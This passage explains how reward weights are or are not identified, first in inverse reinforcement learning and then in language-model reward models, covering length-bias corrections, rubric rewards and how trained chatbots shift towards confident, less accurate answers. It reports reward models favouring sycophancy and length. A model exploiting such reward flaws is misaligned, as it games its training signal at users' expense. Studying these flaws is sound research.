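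The lane example satisfies every condition about the road, but its true reward is for choosing a lane rather than being in one. The method would find R = 1.11 in the fast lane and 0 in the slow lane, up to a constant. Since 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, this fits the driver perfectly, but it gives the feature a weight of 0 when its true weight is 1. Letting R depend on the action would allow the true weight, but also every other weight.

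### Choosing one reward by convention

The alternative is to select one reward from all those that fit, which is called normalization. Economists usually set the reward of one action in each state to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) generalizes this by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy ν, which can be any rule for picking actions. If the average is zero, the paper obtains the reward in three steps.

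1. Estimate the observed choice probabilities π and take their logarithms.
2. Add up these logarithms, with discounting, for someone who takes action a and then follows ν: q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γE[Σ_b ν(b | s′)q(s′, b)].
3. Subtract the average in each state: r_ν(s, a) = q(s, a) − Σ_b ν(b | s)q(s, b).

They prove that exactly one reward fits the behaviour and satisfies the convention. An analyst can then project this reward onto the features. The software package EconIRL does this by regressing differences in reward between actions on differences in features, as described in its documentation (*Reward Projection and Feature Rank*). A feature that doesn't depend on the action drops out of this regression. If the rewards are not exactly linear in the features, the weights also depend on how much the regression counts each state and action.

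In the lane example the differences are exactly linear, yet the weight still depends on the convention.

| Convention | Weight on picking the fast lane |
|---|---|
| Picking the slow lane is worth zero | 1 |
| Keeping the current lane is worth zero | 10 |
| Changing lanes is worth zero | 0.53 |
| The average squared reward is as small as possible | 0.55 |

For the second row, ν always keeps the current lane. The logarithm of the choice probability is −0.31 for the fast lane and −1.31 for the slow one, so the discounted sum for staying forever is −3.1 in the fast lane and −13.1 in the slow one. Moving to the fast lane and staying there also gives −3.1, so the normalized reward for that move is −3.1 + 13.1 = 10. The true reward is 1 at every step in which the driver picks the fast lane. This convention sets the reward for staying there to zero, so the reward for the move must equal the discounted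 sum of all those true rewards, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The last row weights each state and action by how often the driver produces it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion of this kind. The criterion is appealing because it does not single out an action, but here it gives only about half the true weight.

Kang calls fixing one action's reward a normalization, not a restriction, because it rules out no behaviour. That is correct for predicting the same driver on the same road, but the convention becomes a factual claim about what some action is worth when someone interprets the weights. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the setting, for example when declining every offer plausibly has no immediate reward. If some data include measured rewards for actions drawn from ν, analysts can replace zero with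 the measured average in each state.

When no convention is credible, the analyst can report all the weights that fit. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping the whole set of possible rewards and giving the answer with the smallest worst-case error. If the residual in the lane example must lie between −1 and 1, then k can be anything from −2 to 2, and the weight can be anything from −0.8 to 2.8. The data therefore don't determine the weight's sign. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 1, which could be wrong by as much as 1.8.

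### Questions that need no normalization

Some questions have the same answer for every reward that fits. Van der Laan and colleagues show that log π(a | s) can stand in for the unknown reward when comparing policies. By the choice formula,

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

which is the true reward plus a shaping term with c = −V. Shaping changes the total discounted reward of every policy by the same amount, the average of c over starting states, because the later terms cancel. Differences between policies therefore stay the same. In the lane example, always picking the fast lane is worth 10 more than always picking the slow one under every reward in either table.

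The stand-in works only with the original discount factor and transition probabilities. It can show how much reward a driver would gain or lose by following another rule on the same road, but not on a road where lane changes sometimes fail.

### Debiased weights for a normalized reward

For analysts who do want weights, van der Laan and colleagues define "structural coefficients" as the projection weights of the normalized reward. With features φ, the target is

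θ = E[Σ_a ω(a | s)φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[Σ_a ω(a | s)φ r_ν],

where the average runs over starting states and ω is a second reference policy, which says how much each action counts. One coefficient could be the cost of replacing a bus engine, as in John Rust's classic model of a maintenance manager from 1987. The analyst thus makes two choices: ν determines which reward to project, and ω determines how to project it.

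The simple estimate plugs an estimated r_ν into the formula, so errors in π and q carry over into the result. The debiased version adds one correction for errors in the choice probabilities and another for the gap between q(s, a) and the value implied by the observed next step. Another estimated function determines how much each observed action contributes to these corrections. Like the debiased regressions, this method relies on Neyman orthogonality and cross-fitting, but here each person's whole sequence is kept in one fold.

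Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the estimated coefficients are approximately normal around their target in large samples. The proof assumes the softmax model, a known discount factor and transition probabilities that don't change over time. Every action must have at least some minimum probability in every state, and the feature matrix in the formula must be invertible. The error in log π must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of sequences. Two products must shrink faster than n^(−1/2): the error in the function that sets the contributions times the error in log π, and that same error times the error in q.

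Their simulations test the estimated values of policies but not the estimated coefficients. With 10,000 observed steps, debiasing reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that adapts to losing an option. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% and 94% of 300 runs, respectively, and in 94% and 90% with 2,500 steps. The model for the choice probabilities had the correct form, so the simulations don't show how well the method works when that model fits badly.

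An application to medical care shows how much normalized weights can depend on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. Van der Laan and colleagues used a 1987 survey to reconstruct 731 episodes of acute illness among employed American men. On each day of illness, a man either worked or stayed home, and either saw a physician or didn't. The convention sets the reward for working without a visit to zero. The first three rows below give the normalized rewards on the first day of illness, expressed as weights on a visit, on absence and on their combination. The last row gives the change in total reward if nobody could see a physician in the first three days. This change does not depend on the normalization.

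| Assumed discount factor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician visit | −2.01 | −1.91 | −1.51 | −1.32 | −1.05 |
| Absence from work | −0.41 | −0.34 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Extra effect of both together | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Change from restricting visits | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The change in the last row is positive because it includes only the reward, not the momentary tastes that led some men to see a physician. It hardly varies across the three highest discount factors, while the weight on absence more than quadruples. That weight is significantly negative at discount factors of 0 and 0.5 and significantly positive at 0.95 and 0.99. Whether the records suggest that sick men like or dislike staying home therefore depends on how far ahead the analyst assumes they look.

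## Named attributes in language-model reward models

A chatbot's reward model usually takes the whole prompt and answer as input. The words that carry an answer's content also determine its length, tone and number of cited sources. A residual network that can judge the content can therefore compute these attributes too, and absorb their weights. An engineer can keep trip cost out of a driving model's residual by deleting one input, but a text model has no separate length input to delete.

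*Preference learning in shades of gray* comes close to features plus a residual on text. In the notation used here, its reward is

r = θ·φ + w·h + (products of entries of φ and h).

The features φ are the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The vector h is a language model's encoding of the prompt and answer. If h contains length, the term w·h can absorb the length weight. The products of features with entries of h can absorb it even if h contains no information about length, because when an entry of h is nearly constant, its product with length is nearly proportional to length.

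On the HH-RLHF comparisons, the best of ten language models ranked 72% of pairs correctly from the text alone, 75% with length added and 83% with all four features. The text already determines the length, so the gain from adding length suggests that the encoder had not fully extracted it from the text. A residual built on this encoder might absorb only part of the length effect, and one built on a better encoder might absorb more, but the accuracies can't show how much.

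### What the remaining methods recover

Analysts can still fix the weight on an attribute of text, but its value depends on the method. In the worked example, the reward is r = 0.5a + z, where z is coverage and a = 0.8z + e is length. Post-hoc orthogonalization gives the projection weight of 1.3, while randomised edits that change length but not coverage give the partial weight of 0.5.

An analyst can also strip length out of the representation that the residual receives. A common technique, linear erasure, removes whatever in the representation correlates with the attribute. If the representation consists of a and z, only z − 0.8a survives, which is the coverage beyond what length predicts. The best fit is then

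r = 1.3a + (z − 0.8a),

so this method also gives the projection weight. To recover 0.5, the representation must lose length but keep all of the coverage, including the part that length predicts. A list of the points an answer makes, written in a fixed style, would come close. Linear erasure can also leave traces from which a nonlinear network can reconstruct length, and then the weight is not identifiable at all.

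A cruder option is a residual that depends only on which language model wrote an answer, not on the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI answers to a scientific question. Their logistic model adds a separate term for each language model to a weighted sum of named attributes. These terms capture how good a model's answers are on average, and a ranking based on them had a correlation of 0.92 with the dataset's own leaderboard. Differences in quality among one model's answers can still bias the weights.

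An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points, and the same increase in content missing from the other answer raised it by 4.2 points. After controlling for content, length had no significant effect (−1.2 points). AI judges weighted these attributes differently on the same pairs. For Skywork-Critic, a model trained to judge answers, the effect of more citations was −12.8 points, and two other AI judges strongly favoured longer answers. Weights fitted to AI-generated labels may therefore be a poor guide to what people value.

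### Rubric scores as features

Without a residual, there is no separate network to absorb the effects of the named attributes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude into a rubric of 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored a set of answers on these 89 behaviours and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the constitution.

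The reward is θ·φ, where φ contains the 89 scores. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. At each step of a ranking, the probability that answer i comes next is

e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j),

where the sum runs over the answers not yet ranked. Each model supplied about 800 rankings. Repeated answers from one model tend to be alike, so the researchers also instructed the models to write answers with specified properties, such as one for each rating on a five-point scale. This supplies some of the variation that linear weights need, although items that overlap in meaning may still have imprecise weights.

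To check the fitted rubric reward, Gaebler and colleagues compared it with five neural reward models on requests where helpfulness conflicts with safety. For Gemma and Qwen, it agreed with the neural models about as well as they agreed with each other. For GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tasks. Gaebler and colleagues caution that close agreement is not necessarily desirable, because neural reward models can favour bad behaviour.

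With no residual, changing a weight changes the reward by exactly the amount the formula implies. The researchers raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument, and fine-tuned each language model on the answers that scored highest. The models' answers became more conservative, even on political topics absent from the training data. This is good evidence that people can steer a model by editing reward weights, but not that the fitted weights were right, since the same edit could work from other starting weights.

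As in any linear model, qualities missing from the rubric can bias or shrink the weights. For example, Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Gemma may have ranked answers higher for being sycophantic, or those answers may have had some merit that the rubric missed. In either case, penalizing the item made the trained models less sensitive to users' opinions.

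A limited feature list can also keep bias out. In another test, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels for job recommendations to increasingly favour gender stereotypes. Neural reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models trained with them. The rubric rewards passed on little of it, because the rubric measures whether an answer treats men and women differently but not which it favours. The bias could still have entered through a correlated item.

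### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, attach one halfway up a language model, discard the layers above it, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. GPT-4o then names each feature from texts that activate it. One feature, described as calculations and programming, has a weight of 0.0008.

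The design discards the later layers and any information the autoencoder fails to capture. It also weakens the link between a feature and its meaning. Zhang and colleagues freeze the autoencoder during reward training but keep training the layers beneath it, so the text that activates a feature can change. If longer answers come to activate the ethics feature more strongly, the ethics weight includes an effect of length, and absorption occurs inside a feature instead of in a residual. Naming the features after training helps, but a short description can miss a gradual dependence on length.

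The size of a weight is also hard to interpret, because the layers below can double a feature's activity while its weight halves, leaving the reward unchanged. Reward training took roughly 470 updates with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the final weights may partly reflect their starting values. Zhang and colleagues report that their model performs better than conventional reward models and show that changing the weights of safety features shifts scores as expected. As with the rubric, these results support editing the weights more than reading them as measurements.

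### Why removing the correlation with length goes too far

Length is the best-studied attribute because reward models often favour long answers, and chatbots trained on them become wordy. In the HH-RLHF preference data, chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940.

Many corrections for length bias assume that length affects reward linearly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve instead.

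1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the bias.
2. They train a small network that receives only an answer's length, and maximise the correlation between its output and the reward.
3. They continue training the reward model on the preferences, with a penalty on its correlation with the fitted curve. Every eight steps they switch between updating the reward model and updating the curve.

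The curve rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones.

The function of length that correlates best with the reward is the average reward at each length, m(a) = E[r | a]. Its covariance with the reward equals the variance of m(a), so if the small network fits perfectly, the penalty is zero only when answers of every length have the same average reward.

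That is too strict if longer answers are better on average for good reasons. Suppose that the raters in the worked example have no length bias at all, so that r = z. Fuller answers tend to be longer, so the average reward at length a is still 0.8a. Removing it leaves

z − 0.8a.

This reward penalizes padding, which may be desirable, but it also penalizes the words needed to cover more material. One more unit of coverage, with the usual 0.8 of extra length, now adds 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 instead of 1. If the variables are normally distributed, the corrected reward ranks the fuller answer higher in only about 70% of pairs, down from all of them under the original reward.

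Zhao and colleagues found that their correction lowered accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, which made up 58% of the test data. Accuracy rose on the other pairs and fell slightly overall. They conclude that the model had stopped using length as a shortcut. But the same pattern would appear if length were a legitimate sign of content that the model could not measure well. Their tests of answers chosen with the corrected reward, or written by models trained with it, are more informative. These answers were less wordy and won more often after adjustment for length.

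A correction aimed only at padding would subtract the partial effect of length. For the original reward, r = 0.5a + z, this means subtracting 0.5a, which leaves z. Comparisons can show how much raters favour length at a given level of coverage, but they can't show whether that preference is a bias, so someone still has to decide whether the 0.5 should be removed.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It edits the final weights of a trained reward model, which multiply the model's internal representation of an answer. It uses rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer to learn which internal signal represents length. It then finds the direction in the representation that varies with this signal across ordinary answers, and reduces the reward's dependence on that direction. Coverage also varies with length in ordinary answers, so at full strength the edit would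 turn a reward of 0.5a + z into about 0.37(z − 0.8a).

Across five reward models, the method raised average accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage points on three benchmarks designed to expose such biases. An overcorrected reward also scores well where the better answer usually has less of the attribute the bias favors. A limit on how much an edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data partly guards against overcorrection.

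### Correcting one attribute can change another

Even a correction of the right size can have side effects once a chatbot trains on the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward's "linear reliance" on a set of attributes as what this account calls the projection weights. Its standard correction multiplies one attribute by its weight and subtracts the result from the reward. This sets that weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged on the data used to compute the weights, but training the chatbot changes the distribution of answers.

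Suppose that length and confidence each have variance 1 among a chatbot's answers, with a correlation of −0.5 because hedging adds words. The reward r is length + 0.5 × confidence. Standard RLHF training penalizes departures from the starting chatbot, and at its optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where β is the penalty's strength. If the attributes are normally distributed and β is 1, each attribute's average shifts by its covariance with the reward.

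| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length + 0.5 × confidence | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 × confidence | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Removing the length term makes the chatbot more confident, although the weight on confidence has not changed, because the incentive to give longer answers had been cancelling the incentive to give confident ones.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a neural reward minus a penalty for length, using four random seeds for each penalty level. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest level, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (word pieces). The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Some of the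 lost accuracy may come from the model having fewer words to work out an answer, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the shift towards confidence.

They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. In the proof, the reward, the correction and the test data stay the same, but four different starting chatbots lead to different outcomes. Training a chatbot on the corrected reward and measuring several attributes of its answers does distinguish these outcomes. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to distinguish them.

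Their re-evaluation of one published length correction supports computing weights within prompts. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were stronger than before it. A chatbot trained on such a reward chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure makes the correction look more effective than it is.

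### Whether readable parts predict behaviour

Even when a reward splits exactly into interpretable parts, those parts may fail to predict the effect of a change. For example, the projection weight of 1.3 overstates the effect of padding.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested this kind of prediction on the internal parts of two neural reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers with two parts per layer. The final score is a weighted sum of the outputs of these 64 parts, plus a contribution from the input and a constant, so each part has an exact share of the score. Nadaf then replaced each part's activity on a preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measured how much the score changed.

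A part's share did not predict how much the score changed when that part was replaced. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one pair, the part of Skywork with the largest share (5.6) was in the last layer, but the part whose replacement changed the score most (by 30.3) was in the first. Early parts supply information to everything after them, and later parts can compensate for one another.

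Each average uses only three pairs of answers, as Nadaf acknowledges. Another complication is that ArmoRM combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt, while the library by default represents this combination by a simple average. The result also concerns parts of a network rather than named attributes.

Nadaf's other tests come closer to named attributes. One test used contrasting texts to extract a direction for each of six concepts, then compared each direction with the one that raises Skywork's reward. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both pointed towards higher reward, with cosine similarities of 0.26 and 0.25, so the extracted directions may share something other than the concepts they are named after. Verbosity also pointed towards higher reward (0.32), but in a direct test with three pairs, Skywork gave the longer version a lower score on average.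 Three pairs are far too few to be conclusive, but the disagreement shows why an auditor should check a readable component by changing the text itself and measuring the effect on reward.

### ArmoRM's labelled scores

ArmoRM's interpretable attributes are named before training. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train the model to predict 19 kinds of rating, such as honesty, code style and verbosity. They then freeze these predictions and use preference data to train a second network, which reads the prompt and sets the weight on each score. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Because the ratings determine the scores, the preference data cannot change what the "honesty" score measures, which is an advantage over features that keep changing while the reward trains.

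The weights are harder to interpret. The 19 scores include two for helpfulness, one trained on ratings by people and one on ratings by GPT-4, and the preference data may do little to determine how the weight is divided between them. Most of the scores also correlate strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset. In the worked example, a score that measured coverage perfectly would become z − 0.8a. A component adjusted this way would no longer predict the helpfulness rating, although it would still be called helpfulness.

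A score's label can be tested on pairs of answers whose human ratings differ on the named attribute and roughly agree on the others. This is a better test than checking whether the score is higher for the answer people prefer. On that check, a perfect measure of complexity would fail whenever people choose the simpler answer, and a measure of general quality could pass with almost any label. HelpSteer, one of ArmoRM's training datasets, has separate human ratings for five attributes, so a similar dataset that ArmoRM has not trained on could supply suitable pairs.

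### The missing test of weight recovery

The rubric reward, the sparse-autoencoder reward and ArmoRM have no separate network to supply what the named terms miss, so they are not models of features plus a residual. The length corrections start from a neural reward with no named terms. These studies can show whether a language model scores attributes well enough to use them as features, and whether editing a weight has the intended effect, but not how much of a named weight would be absorbed by a residual that takes the text as input.

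Literature searches found no direct test of whether a named attribute in a language-model reward model keeps its weight when a flexible residual is added. A related paper, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), represents each user's preferences as a weighted sum of learned features. In synthetic data with known attributes, some learned features matched attributes used to generate the data, such as formality and conciseness. GPT-4 labelled the features from the answers that scored highest and lowest on each. The experiment tests only whether the features are recognisable.

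A direct test would plant known weights in simulated preferences over real text.

1. For each prompt, write outlines that cover different numbers of points, and have a language model write each outline up at several lengths.
2. Count each answer's length and take its coverage from the outline. Select answers so that the two have a chosen correlation, such as 0.8.
3. Calculate each reward as 0.5a + z, and simulate choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
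4. Fit every method from several random starting points, and compare the weights with both the partial and the projection weight.
5. Repeat with a planted length weight of zero.

The theory predicts most of the results for large samples. The table assumes standardized, normally distributed variables and a correlation of 0.8.

| Method | Planted weight 0.5 | Planted weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length only, no residual | about 1.15 | about 0.7 |
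| Residual reads the whole answer | depends on training | depends on training |
| The same model after post-hoc orthogonalization | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Residual reads a linearly erased representation | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Residual reads only the outline | 0.5 | 0 |
| Randomised edits to length | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column matters most for audits, because an auditor who mistook 0.8 for a partial weight would conclude that raters favoured long answers when they had ignored length. With 10,000 simulated choices, the outline-based weight would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish the two kinds of weight easily.

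Theory can fill in every row except the second. For that row, experimenters could measure how far the weight moves between random starts, and whether it moves further with a larger language model or longer training. They should also vary the correlation between length and coverage, because at zero correlation the partial and projection weights are equal, and every method except the jointly trained residual could look roughly right.

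Simulated raters follow the assumed formula exactly, but real raters may not. In a second stage, people could compare versions of the same outline written at randomly chosen lengths. Researchers could use these choices to estimate the partial weight without relying on any residual, then check whether a model fitted to ordinary comparisons from the same people gives a similar estimate.
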